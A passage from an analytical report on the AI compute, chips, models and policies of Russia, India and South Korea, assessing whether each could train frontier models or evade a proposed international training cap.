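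Other evidence suggests that Russia has received few Ascend chips. In April, Epoch AI (2026) assigned every Ascend to China in its estimate of who owned the world's AI chips, because it had no evidence of significant sales elsewhere. In August, Vedomosti's *ПАКи с китайскими GPU могут выйти на российский рынок в 2027 году* (2026) reported that complete systems with Chinese GPUs might reach the Russian market in 2027, though people in the industry did not expect them to replace Nvidia's on a large scale. Huawei may have a newer training chip by then, since it plans to launch the 960DT in the first quarter of 2027, according to Reuters' *China's Huawei Sets 2027 Launch For New AI Chips* (2026).

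Renting Huawei's chips may be quicker than buying them. On November 30, Huawei's cloud business began offering clusters of Ascend 950s to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). A Russian developer who could get access would not have to wait for deliveries, but Huawei would keep the chips and could end the service.

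Chinese chips also need different software. Developers write for Nvidia's chips using the company's CUDA programming platform. In June 2026 Sberbank's first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, called CUDA one of the secrets of Nvidia's success and said that any alternative chip would struggle to set a new standard, as Bryanski and Fabrichnaya reported in *Russia's Sberbank offers AI model to Global South states*. Running a finished model on another chip is easier than training one. The Russian IT group T1 tried more than 20 models on alternatives to Nvidia and concluded that the cost of running them could fall severalfold, according to CNews' *ИТ-холдинг «Т1» проверил более 20 ИИ-моделей на альтернативах Nvidia* (2026). Chinese chips might therefore help Russian training indirectly at first, by running finished models and freeing Nvidia chips to train new ones.

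### Chips made in Russia

Russia designs processors but cannot manufacture modern ones. Before 2022, TSMC in Taiwan made them for the Russian firms MCST and Baikal Electronics. After Russia invaded Ukraine, TSMC stopped deliveries and Taiwan banned the export of modern processors to Russia. More than 300,000 finished or partly finished Baikal processors stayed in Taiwan. The Russian government considered moving production to the Chinese manufacturers SMIC and Hua Hong, but The Russia Program reports that they refused because they feared American sanctions. These were general-purpose processors, which are easier to make than AI chips.

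Sberbank is now buying into Russia's chip industry. In January 2026 it paid 27 billion roubles, about $356 million, for 41.9% of Element, which makes roughly half of Russia's microelectronics. By the end of the summer it had raised its share to 49.8%. It holds the stake through a company that is meant to consolidate the country's chip production, according to Kommersant's *«Сбер» разработал собственный чип для ИИ-вычислений* (2026). However, Element's factories mostly serve defence and industry. Russia's most advanced chipmaking plan aims for 65-nanometre technology by 2030, which would be about 25 years behind the leaders.

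On November 28, 2026, Sberbank also presented a prototype AI processor that calculates with light and performs more than a trillion operations per second. If these are comparable to the H100's 8-bit operations, Sberbank would need nearly 2,000 prototypes to match one H100. The bank says it aims to run models with less energy, and such processors may achieve this long before they can be used to train large models.

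Gateway House is more favourable and credits Russia with a sovereign AI industry "from chips to foundation models". The Russian authorities seem less confident about the chips. In October 2026 a government working group proposed allowing foreign AI hardware in state systems and critical infrastructure because there was no domestic alternative, as CNews' *Иностранные графические процессоры допустят к работе на критической инфраструктуре и госсистемах России* (2026) reported.

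### GigaChat and YandexGPT

Sberbank has kept releasing models despite the shortage. In March 2026 it launched GigaChat Ultra with a reasoning mode. On November 30 it announced GigaCode Agentic, which can carry out multi-step tasks on its own and has the skills of a programmer and a cybersecurity specialist, according to CNews' *В Сбербанке разработана универсальная агентная модель с навыками программиста* (2026). Yandex had added reasoning to YandexGPT by September 2025 and was testing its assistant Alice as an agent in its browser.

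It is less clear how much of this work is Russian. The Russia Program repeats reports that some of the best-known Russian AI products of 2024 and 2025, including models from Sberbank and Yandex, are Chinese models with extra training. It does not name the models, so the reports are weak evidence about any particular model, and they do not cover GigaChat Ultra. The Russia Program also argues that Russian companies have too few chips to train large language models from scratch, starting with random weights instead of someone else's finished model.

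That argument goes too far. If Sberbank really has 9,000 GPUs, then even if all of them are A100s, it could perform as many operations as were used to train DeepSeek-R1 in about six weeks at 40% utilisation. That is enough to train a large model from scratch, and a training run of that size would be four times MIRI's cap. Sberbank might still prefer to start from Chinese weights, because that costs less and leaves more computing for other work.

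Independent comparisons give only a rough idea of how good the models are. In early 2025, models from Sberbank and Yandex placed 12th and 17th of 44 in a ranking that Dobrynin attributes to Chatbot Arena, a platform for comparing chatbots. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and OpenAI's GPT-4o took the top places. A rank does not show how far apart two models are, and Sberbank and Yandex have since released newer models.

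In September 2025, Russian industry leaders said that the country was about six months behind its global competitors. Govorit Moskva's *Герман Греф заявил об отставании российских нейросетей от китайских моделей ИИ* reported that a year later, at a Sberbank conference, Gref said Russia was six months behind Chinese models. If Chinese models are about six months behind American ones, then by Gref's estimate Russia is about a year behind the frontier, and either the gap has doubled or the earlier claim was too optimistic.

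Gref added that he feared the gap would last. He said success now depends on running many experiments at once, which takes a lot of computing. Kommersant's *Греф назвал причину отставания российских ИИ-моделей от китайских* (2026) reports his view that Chinese companies have no such limit, though the queue for Huawei's chips suggests otherwise. Gref has an interest in blaming the hardware because he is trying to get more of it, but frontier laboratories do spend much of their computing on experiments.

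Sberbank is offering its technology to developing countries that want models trained on their own content. Vedyakhin acknowledged to Reuters that such a model would at first be "slower and not as smart" as those of Anthropic, xAI or DeepSeek. He also thinks that adding parameters no longer helps users much and that the next step is to make models smaller. This may be sound business advice, but Sberbank also has an interest in promoting it because it cannot train very large models. *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race* (Kiselev, 2026) calls GigaChat a niche product for the Russian market, especially the state sector.

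### T-Bank's Chinese foundation

T-Bank, a large Russian online bank formerly called Tinkoff, says openly that it builds on a foreign model. In late 2024 it released two language models, T-lite and T-Pro, based on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen 2.5. T-Bank continued Qwen's training with Russian web pages, books, computer code and its own data, then trained the models further to answer in the way it wanted. After Alibaba released Qwen 3, T-Bank used it for T-Pro 2.0. The bank estimates that this method saves up to 90% of the cost of training from scratch.

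This works very well for a company with few chips, but it makes T-Bank's progress depend on Alibaba's. The bank can keep using Qwen 3 whatever happens, because nobody can recall weights it has already downloaded. But if Alibaba stopped publishing models, T-Bank would have to pay the other 90% for its next model and find the improvements it now gets free itself.

A model's official status as Russian is poor evidence that a Russian company trained it from scratch. Since 2016 the state has kept a register of domestic software whose makers get preference in government purchasing. The register did not restrict foreign open-source code, so companies could build on such code and still qualify as Russian. Separate conditions for AI software took effect only in March 2026.

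### The people who left

Russia's digital minister said that about 100,000 IT specialists, a tenth of the country's total, left in 2022. Many went soon after the invasion and others after the mobilisation that September. Most had never worked on large AI models, so the direct loss to AI research was smaller. The loss of small groups matters more to that research. In 2022 Sberbank released Kandinsky, an image generator meant to compete with OpenAI's, and many of its developers left the country soon afterwards. One of them joked to Dobrynin's source that almost all of Russia's best specialists in the field had ended up in one rented flat in Yerevan, the Armenian capital. He soon found a job with a Western company.

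Russia has tried to keep its experts by raising pay and opening research centres in Kazan and Novosibirsk, but Dobrynin considers this far too little. Putin said in November 2026 that Russian AI researchers were among the most cited in the world. Both may be right, since Russia can train and employ good scientists, as its steady release of models suggests, and still lose those with the most experience of large projects.

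Nebius is the clearest example of what went abroad. Yandex's founder, Arkady Volozh, set up the computing company in the Netherlands, and in 2025 it agreed to supply Microsoft with AI computing for several billion dollars. Kiselev argues that no company based in Russia could have signed such a contract, partly because of sanctions and partly because foreign clients would not trust the Russian state with their data. In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a data centre Nebius was planning in New Jersey would have about 380,000 H100-equivalents, nearly 30 times the middle estimate for Russia. People from the Russian industry can therefore build at this scale abroad.

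### What the Russian state pays for and wants

State spending on AI is hard to add up, because much of it passes through tax breaks and state-owned companies. Skolkovo, a government-created technology centre, gives promising start-ups grants of up to $5 million and exempts them from tax. State companies also invest directly. Estimates of the size of the Russian AI market vary too widely to substitute for a budget, from the 170 billion roubles mentioned above to 1.9 trillion for 2024, depending on what the analyst counts as AI.

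Known figures suggest that Russia spends far less on AI than frontier developers do. The hardware for Colossus cost $7 billion, more than five times the forecast for AI hardware spending in all of Russia in 2025. Sberbank's first purchase of Element shares cost about a twentieth as much as Colossus. Kiselev notes that Russia's spending on research and development has barely changed as a share of its economy since 2010.

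In December 2024 Putin said that Russia must become a world leader in creating and using AI, and in May 2026 he called it one of only three countries able to develop their own models for sensitive work such as defence and government. At Sberbank's annual AI conference on November 26, 2026, he ordered the development of large and small nuclear power plants for AI and proposed updating the national AI strategy, which runs to 2036. *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026), a report by the state news agency Sputnik, gives two reasons why he wants Russian models. The first is political control, because he believes that a model trained on foreign values quietly passes them on to millions of users. The second is security of supply, because he does not want anyone abroad to be able to shut everything down.

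Russia's new AI law, which the lower house of parliament passed on July 8, 2026, serves the first aim. Models that pass a security check by federal agencies can become "trusted AI", which gives them an advantage in state purchasing. AI systems must also conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values", a requirement the Russian IT industry has criticised. Dobrynin argues that tight censorship also uses computing power and labour that Russia can hardly spare.

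Chinese open-weight models give Putin only half of what he wants. Nobody in Beijing can switch off a copy of Qwen on a Russian server, but Qwen's developers trained it under Chinese rules and on data they chose. A company can change some of what the model learned with further training, as T-Bank does, but a government that wants to decide what a model learns from the beginning needs one trained domestically.

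Neither aim requires superintelligence, or even a frontier model. In the same speech Putin said that having the latest AI does not guarantee technological superiority, and he doubted that the huge sums going into the most advanced models would pay off. Maxim Oreshkin, a deputy head of his administration, told Gref's audience in September that how people use a model matters much more than making it better. Together with the spending, these remarks suggest that Russia mainly wants models that are good enough and under its control, though the remarks may be excuses for falling behind. Russia's priorities could change if its leaders came to believe that superintelligence was close and would determine who held power.

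### What a Russian frontier model would take

To make a serious attempt, Russia would first need about eleven times as many chips. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days takes 145,000 H100s, and the middle estimate of what Russia has is 13,000. If the United States lifted its sanctions, the chips would cost around $4.5 billion, a large but not impossible sum for Russia. Ending sanctions would probably do more for Russian AI than any domestic programme.

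Without Nvidia, Russia would need China's full support. At the price per H100-equivalent of Huawei's Horinger data centre, 145,000 would cost about $11.5 billion, nearly nine times the forecast spending on all Russian AI hardware in 2025. They would also use a sixth of Huawei's output for 2026. Beijing would have to give Sberbank priority over ByteDance, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and it has so far shown no sign of doing so.

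Even this would only bring Russia to the level of mid-2025. The largest runs of late 2026 may need more computing power than all the chips Huawei makes in a year can provide. To match them, Russia would have to borrow most of the computing power China has installed. It would also need people experienced in such runs, either Chinese engineers or some of the emigrants, and years of practice with Huawei's software.

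Better algorithms reduce the computing Russia needs to catch up. MIRI's best guess is that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls twentyfold each year. At that rate, a model as good as Grok 4 would have taken 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP by July 2026, which 13,000 H100s could perform in eight weeks. This may be why a country with so few chips can plausibly claim to be only about a year behind. But catching up this way depends on other countries finding the improvements and letting them spread. To go beyond the frontier, Russian researchers would have to find the next improvements themselves, and the experiments this requires are what Gref has said Russia cannot afford.

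China's position therefore matters more than anything Russia can do alone. If China joined a halt and enforced it, Russia would lose the prospect of getting Ascend chips and new Qwen models. It would still have its ageing Nvidia chips and the weights it had already downloaded. With these it could break the training cap within days, but it would struggle to overtake the models that others had stopped improving. If China refused to join, it could train a stronger model on its own chips sooner than it could equip Russia to train one.

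## How India subsidises access to imported chips

India can openly buy the Nvidia chips that Russia has to smuggle, so money limits its computing power more than sanctions do. Its main programme is the IndiaAI Mission, which pays some or all of the bill when Indian developers rent AI chips from private companies. The government approved it in March 2024 with a five-year budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time), which is about 2% of the cost of Colossus 2 at full size. Computing subsidies take a little over 40% of the budget, according to the Takshashila Institution's *India AI Mission* (2026), and the rest pays for datasets, training courses and help for start-ups.

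### How developers get cheap computing

Cloud companies buy and own the chips, and bid to supply them at an hourly price. After three rounds, the lowest bids for each type of chip (the L1 prices) averaged about ₹115 per GPU-hour, meaning one chip for one hour, and an H100 cost about ₹140, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026). The winners include Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and Yotta Data Services, all parts of large Indian business groups. Winners join an approved list for 36 months, which the government can extend by a year.

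Developers then apply through an online portal for a number of GPU-hours, and a committee reviews the larger requests. Sources differ on how much the state pays. A government press release, NeGD (2025), promised to cover up to 40% of a user's costs. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* reports that the state pays the full cost for foundation models, the large general models that other developers adapt, and 40% for other work. *India AI Stack* (2026), from the government's press office, PIB, describes support for up to 25% of costs through grants and equity. The terms may have changed over time. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam* reports that the state also planned to take a small stake in one developer in exchange for computing.

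Most other users pay about ₹65 an hour, close to the average bid minus a 40% subsidy. PIB puts the usual price abroad at more than ₹200 an hour.

### Few hours granted on 38,000 chips

In February 2026 the official count was 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs (AI chips designed by Google). This count covers chips that companies have agreed to offer, some of which may not have been running yet. In June 2025 companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 chips approved by then, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*.

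Larger GPU counts in the press are less certain. On February 17 the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said India would add 20,000 GPUs within a week (Republic World, 2026). Five weeks later his ministry still gave the total as just over 38,000. An undated report, *MeitY adds 24000 GPUs to strengthen AI innovation*, gives a total of 62,000 and mentions a goal of 200,000.

Many of the chips are poorly suited to training large models. The first round of bidding brought in 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s, which have more memory than H100s but compute at the same speed. Together, the H100s and H200s have slightly more computing power than all of Russia has, by the middle estimate. If the government gathered them for one training run at 40% utilisation, the run would pass MIRI's cap in two days but would need almost three years to repeat Grok 4's training. Some of the full 38,000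 chips are slower than an H100, but even if none were, repeating that training with all of them would take about a year.

Developers have used only a small part of this capacity. By August 2026 the government had granted 237 projects a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, which the pool could supply in ten days. The grant figures come from a minister's reply to parliament, reported in ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

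The figure is probably too low, because two grants appear to exceed it. Sarvam, a start-up in Bengaluru, received computing worth ₹2.47 billion, which would pay for 17.6 million hours on H100s. BharatGen, a group of universities led by the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Bombay, received about ₹9.9 billion, enough for about 70 million more. The total is 88 million hours, so the reply or the news report may have written lakhs (hundreds of thousands) instead of millions. If so, the correct figure is 93 million hours, which would still use the whole pool for little more than three months.

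A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake" of the chips in India. The government therefore plans to let the cloud companies sell their spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. Under new terms for the next 10,000 GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time in advance and allocate it to developers as they apply. At the average price so far, this would cost about ₹50 billion, nearly half the Mission's budget.

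Yet developers have asked for far more computing than the pool contains. Sachdeva, in *From Proposals to Products*, counts 506 proposals for models, 43 of which needed more than 2,000 GPUs each, or at least 86,000 in total. The government chose only 12 developers, so most of the others would have to pay the unsubsidised part of the price themselves. The lease terms may be a problem even for those who can pay. Abhijeet Kate, a consultant quoted in *India's AI compute race* (Singh, 2026), says a seven-day limit on leases creates a real risk for companies adapting a model.

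The Mission has also spent slowly. It spent ₹192 million in its first financial year. The government then cut its spending estimate for the second year from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion, and budgeted ₹10 billion for the third. Together, the three years come to less than a fifth of the five-year budget.

### What Sarvam could do with 4,096 H100s

Sarvam received the largest early allotment, 4,096 H100s in Yotta's data centres. *IndiaAI allocates Rs 111 crore in GPU subsidies* gives the bill as ₹2.47 billion, of which the state paid 40%. At ₹140 an hour, that covers all the chips for about six months. If they ran without a break at 40% utilisation, they could perform:

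4,096 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 × 15.8 million seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is 26 times MIRI's cap, which the cluster could pass in a week, but only about a twentieth of Grok 4's training run.

Sarvam used the chips to train two models, Sarvam 30B and Sarvam 105B, named for their billions of parameters. They probably needed only a small part of the available computing. A common rule of thumb for estimating the size of a training run is:

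training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Both of Sarvam's models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters, called active parameters, for each token (a word or part of a word). If a tenth of their parameters are active and each model was trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens, training both took between 0.8 and 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or 3–6% of the ceiling. Training Sarvam 105B alone might have taken more or less compute than MIRI's cap allows. These assumptions are based on typical models, and the true total could be higher. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which is about the same size as Sarvam 105B, took 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a fifth of Sarvam's ceiling.

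Developers also use computing for experiments, failed runs and post-training, and they waste some of it. Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long runs, and that its chips often sat idle while ordinary processors prepared the data. Later, with Nvidia's networking and software, training speed rose almost in proportion to the number of chips, up to more than 4,096. This is a sales document, but it suggests that an Indian team can now run a cluster of that size.

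Chips were probably not Sarvam's only limit. Under MIRI's best guess about algorithms, 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP would have been enough by July 2026 to train a model as good as Grok 4. Sarvam nominally had slightly more compute than that, but it compares the models it released with gpt-oss-120B.

BharatGen's grant is about four times as large. If all of it were spent on H100s at ₹140 an hour, it could pay for a training run of about 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth the size of Grok 4's. That run would take about 8,000 H100s for a year, and the first round alone supplied at least that many.

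### Models for 22 languages

Sarvam released its two models at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Both handle 22 Indian languages, and anyone can download them. Sachdeva reports that Sarvam 105B scored 90.6% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, 98.6% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.7% on a programming test. It matched or beat gpt-oss-120B on several measures. Sarvam reported these scores itself, and many models now come close to full marks on the first two tests, so the scores are weak evidence of how close the model is to the frontier.

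At the same summit, BharatGen presented Param2, which has 17 billion parameters and also covers 22 languages. BharatGen plans to work up to a model with trillions of parameters.

Three more developers released models in November 2026, including Soket and ZenteiQ. Soket's EKA-1 is for banking, financial services and cybersecurity. ZenteiQ's Dhīr models have two and five billion parameters and can run on a phone without an internet connection, which suits them to defence and remote areas, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026).

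The third developer, Chariot, trained a language model and a speech model from scratch. Its main innovation is an alphabet of 350 letters that represents 1,012 characters from 12 Indian scripts, so the model can recognise what related languages have in common. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) reports that the alphabet splits Indian text into as little as 40% of the tokens that OpenAI's method produces. It also makes the model 5–8% better at Indian languages for the same amount of computing. This progress is useful mainly for processing Indian languages with less computing, and would not help much in building a more capable general model.

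Sarvam now plans a model with a trillion parameters, which would be ready around February 2027 on the schedule reported in 凤凰网's *印度芯片补贴升级2.0，AI野心遭遇百种方言考验* (2026). A trillion parameters would not necessarily put the model near the frontier, because the number of parameters is a poor guide to the size of the training run. If the model used 40 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 20 trillion tokens, training would take about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, or five weeks on Sarvam's 4,096 chips.

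An official said in November that some Indian models had reached "up to 80 per cent" of the capacity of leading frontier models, according to Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026). The official did not say how this was measured, so the figure means little.

### Sarvam sells Chinese models

On November 17, 2026, Sarvam's co-founder Vivek Raghavan warned that relying on foreign models could make India a digital colony, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). That week, Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models for other companies. It offers Sarvam's own model and open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai. Critics objected that Sarvam was selling access to Chinese models after the state had supported it to make India independent in AI.

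The founders replied that building models is expensive and that this income would help pay for it. They also said private investors had paid for all of Token Factory's chips and Indian customers' data would stay in India. According to Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026), the government accepted this, found no misuse of its support, and treats the company's commercial services as separate.

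Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day with one DeepSeek model. So Indian demand for cheap general-purpose AI is large, and India's best-known developer meets much of it with Chinese weights. If a halt stopped new Chinese releases, Sarvam would be in the same position as T-Bank in Russia, though Sarvam also trains its own models from scratch.

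Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, blame government policy. They cite the news site ThePrint's analysis of 304 computing subsidy approvals up to October 8, 2026. Developers of foundation models got 83% of the ₹12.75 billion committed, while researchers and students got 0.8%. Some researchers received only ₹18. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan think India needs many companies experimenting at every level of the industry.

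Hari Balaji of the consultancy EY India disagrees. He told Singh that India should give its subsidised chips to a few strong developers, because the benefits of scale grow quickly in frontier AI. Spreading the chips widely may do more for the Indian economy, but a state that wanted to challenge a halt would need to concentrate its chips as Balaji suggests, and on a far larger scale.

### Who owns the big data centres

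The public pool is small next to what private companies plan to build. In February 2026 all Indian data centres could draw about 960 megawatts, much of it for ordinary computing, and PIB expects 9,200 megawatts by 2030. It lists commitments of ₹1.25 trillion by Google, ₹1.5 trillion by Microsoft and ₹2.9 trillion by Amazon, in total more than 50 times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. The commitments cover more than AI chips, and some of the money is due only by 2030.

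The table compares these plans with the computing India's government can influence more directly. The last column shows how long it would take to repeat Grok 4's training run using all of a project's chips at 40% utilisation.

| Project | Who controls the chips | Stage | Size | Time to repeat Grok 4's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI pool | Private cloud companies, mostly Indian | In the pool, February 2026 | 38,000 GPUs | About a year, if all were H100s |
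| Secure national cluster | Indian government | Under construction, February 2026 | 3,000 GPUs | 13 years at H100 speed, less with newer chips |
| Yotta, Delhi | Indian company | Planned, August 2026 | 95,000 GPUs | Five months at H100 speed, less with newer chips |
| Google, Visakhapatnam | American company | Committed, February 2026 | 1,000 megawatts | Under two weeks, if it computes as much per megawatt as Colossus 2 |

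Google's site in Visakhapatnam could therefore hold about 30 times as much computing power as the public pool. But unless India seized the site, Google would decide who uses it and could intervene from abroad to stop an unwelcome training run.

Yotta's plan would help India more as a holdout, because an Indian company would own the chips. Compute Forecast's *Yotta’s $7.5B GPU Bet Reshapes India’s AI Race* puts the cost at $7.5 billion, six times the IndiaAI Mission's budget. A plan reported in the trade press is weak evidence that Yotta will find the money. If it does, India will have a privately owned cluster that can, within months, repeat the largest training run of mid-2025.

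### Power and money

India has enough electricity for such projects. Peak demand in the 2025–26 financial year was 242 gigawatts, and shortages were 0.03%. The 9.2 gigawatts of data centres expected by 2030 would add less than 4% to that peak. Supplying a single site reliably is harder. Rajesh Chhabra of the software company Acronis told Singh that power and grid reliability could become as serious a constraint as the shortage of GPUs.

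India has much less capital for AI than the US. Business Today's *India invested just $15 billion in AI against $757 billion in US* (2026) puts US investment at fifty times India's. Sarvam had raised $54 million when it released its first models. It later raised $300 million at a valuation of $1.5 billion, but even the $300 million would buy fewer than 10,000 H100s.

Indian customers don't yet provide enough income to close the gap. OpenAI charges less than $5 a month in India. Hemant Mohapatra, a partner at Lightspeed, estimates in Business Today's *The Sarvam Moment* that Indian companies spend "low hundreds of million" dollars on AI at best. Mohapatra expects this to grow to tens of billions, but has reason to be optimistic because Lightspeed invests in Sarvam.

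### India's own chips

India has no factory that can make modern AI chips. A ministry statement in Digital India's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Ecosystem with Affordable Compute and Startup Support* describes GPUs as "primarily manufactured in one country". Raghavan told Business Today that India is not in the chip race today and will have to import chips, though this might change in about five years.

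The government is spending far more on chips than on AI models. By August 2026 it had approved 12 semiconductor projects with a total investment of ₹1.64 trillion, and three had begun commercial production. On August 31 it started a second fund of $13.4 billion, which pays up to half of chip design companies' early costs. Vaishnaw hopes that in about six years India will make all the chips it needs.

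These projects include chip factories and packaging plants, but none has a process advanced enough to make a modern GPU. Sachdeva notes that India lacks five-nanometre-class manufacturing. The H100 is made with that class of process. Tom's Hardware's *India targets creating homegrown GPUs within 2 years* describes a plan for Indian-designed GPUs and also covers SHAKTI and VEGA, two families of Indian processors. Those processors are general-purpose designs and could not replace an H100. If India designed a competitive GPU soon, it would still need a foreign company such as TSMC to make it and high-bandwidth memory from abroad, both of which a coalition could block.

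### A small group with the right experience

Few people in India have trained a large model from scratch. At Sarvam, India's leading developer, 30 to 40 people work on models, and a core group of about 15 builds its language models. A team this small can now build a respectable model, but losing a handful of its members could set Sarvam back badly.

Omprakash Subbarao, who runs the research and development arm of the Indian Institute of Science, told Singh that India lacks frontier researchers who work on designing new models, selecting training data and understanding how models work internally. He thinks general AI courses can't fill that gap. The Mission's subsidies do little for such researchers, given their 0.8% share.

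India does produce such people, but many leave. Ashish Vaswani and Niki Parmar took their first degrees in India and later worked at Google in the United States, where they and six others wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. Engineers who stayed in India have mostly done other work. Kate estimates that about 60% of demand for the subsidised chips comes from start-ups that want to run chatbots and similar services, and only a small part from companies that train large models.

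India ranks third, after the United States and China, in a Stanford University comparison of national AI activity published in 2025, but it accounts for less than 1% of the world's AI patents. A country of 1.4 billion people can rank high in overall activity because it has many AI users and developers, yet still be short of the frontier researchers a holdout would need.

### Does India want the frontier?

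Official documents mostly describe a different aim, which is to spread useful AI through farming, health care, schools, courts and public services. PIB calls this national approach an "AI diffusion" strategy. The Takshashila Institution found 11 mentions of AI in the 2026 budget speech, all about such uses. The institution sees the Indian models mainly as a way for citizens to deal with public services in their own languages, by text or speech.

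The subsidised models fit the stated aim, although giving most of the money to companies that build models may seem to contradict it. The models are small or medium-sized, most focus on Indian languages or particular industries, and several can run on cheap devices. If the government were aiming for the frontier, it would probably put most of its chips into one project, and it would not have cut the Mission's estimated spending by more than half in its second year.

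Security is a second aim, and it could lead India further. The 3,000-GPU national cluster is for "sovereign and strategic" uses. For a state data centre in Delhi, the government has also ordered a computer that can perform about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, roughly as many as 1,100 H100s if these are 16-bit operations. In November 2026 officials told Business Standard that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. The government has also asked the defence sector to find uses for models built under the Mission.

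For now, India's armed forces can do a lot with a modest model on an isolated network. If rivals had much stronger systems, or if the United States restricted access to its best models, India would have a military reason to build a model closer to the frontier. It has defied an international technology regime before, by developing nuclear weapons outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

If India did decide to try, it could afford the chips. Repeating Grok 4's training in 100 days would take 145,000 H100s, which would cost about $4.5 billion, less than the government's second semiconductor fund. But India would have to buy them before a halt began. If the United States belonged to the coalition, it could stop further sales of Nvidia chips, and buying from Huawei, the obvious alternative, would require China's permission.

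## How South Korea runs a contest for a national model

South Korea picked a handful of teams to build large models and drops the weakest after each round, whereas India divides its subsidised chips among hundreds of projects. The South Korean government launched its contest, the Independent AI Foundation Model project, in June 2025. It wanted models that Korean organisations could train, change and run without relying on a foreign laboratory. Nam (2026) reported in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* that the target was at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models.

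### Five teams, then four, three and two

Fifteen consortia applied. Ten passed a document review, and in August 2025 the government chose five, led by Naver Cloud (part of the company behind the country's main search engine), LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, NC AI (which grew out of a games company) and the start-up Upstage. The government planned to drop one team about every six months until two remained at the end of 2026, then support those two through 2027.

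In the first round, the state supplied computing power, data and money for recruitment, according to *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026). The government rented computing power equal to about 3,000 H100s from SK Telecom and Naver, two of the five competing teams, and divided it among the other three. With an equal share, each of the three could have passed MIRI's training cap in about a month. The government also spent about $45 million on data, most of it on Korean books, news articles and broadcasts that all five teams could use. Each team received about $2 million more to buy its own data. The teams could also claim about $1.4 million each to hire researchers from abroad, but only Upstage did.

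The contest's total budget is about $350 million, less than a third of the IndiaAI Mission's. Benchmarks count for 40 points out of 100, expert reviews for 35 and user tests for 25.

### Naver's borrowed encoders

The first round ended in a dispute in January 2026. NC AI came last, so the other four should have advanced, but the government also disqualified Naver for using vision and audio encoders from Alibaba's Qwen models. A model that handles pictures and speech needs encoders, which are separate neural networks that turn images and sounds into numbers the language model can process.

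The rules had not made clear which open-weight components a team could use, and the government settled the question only after the teams had submitted their models. It decided that teams could copy foreign designs but had to train every part themselves, starting from fresh weights. Naver replied that it had already developed its own encoders and could swap them in at any time. The government refused to readmit it and held an extra competition for the empty place. The winner was Motif Technologies, a start-up that the Korean AI software company Moreh had spun off in February 2025.

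T-Bank's models in Russia would fail this test because they start from Qwen's weights. Because of the rule, the contest may have lost one of its most experienced developers, but several Korean teams have also practised every stage of training and would depend less on new Chinese weights.

### How Motif trained its model

Motif had fewer than 30 people and had raised only $17 million. Its first model trained from scratch, released in June 2025, had 2.6 billion parameters. Motif 3 has 314 billion, of which it uses about 13 billion for each token. Motif designed it in-house and finished a preview about five months after entering the contest, using about 700 GPUs from the government, according to *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입"* (서, 2026).

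Kan and colleagues put the exact number of chips at 768 B200s, which draw less than two megawatts. The B200 is a newer Nvidia chip that is a little over twice as fast as an H100, so the cluster was equivalent to about 1,700 H100s. They estimate that all the computing for Motif 3, including experiments, would cost about $15 million at current prices. Government figures support this. The science ministry expects to pay about 40 billion won ($30 million) to rent 1,000 GPUs for six months, and at that rate 768 of them would cost $19 million for five months.

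At 40% utilisation, the cluster could perform about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in five months. This is nine times MIRI's cap but less than a fiftieth of Grok 4's training run. The total also covers experiments, so the final run must have been smaller. If Motif used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, the range assumed above for India's Sarvam, pre-training took 0.8 to 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. So a model of this quality might come from a run that MIRI's cap would allow, although MIRI would limit post-training separately.

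### How good Motif 3 is

The ministry asked Artificial Analysis to test the four models in the second round. Its Intelligence Index combined nine tests at the time, including tests of office work, banking tasks, programming, physics and long documents. 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 글로벌 AI 벤치마크 평가 '이변'...후발 주자 모티프 선두* that Motif 3 scored 47, ten points more than the next Korean model. Kan and colleagues say that a gap of ten points or more has almost always meant a large step in ability, such as the one from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Fable 5.

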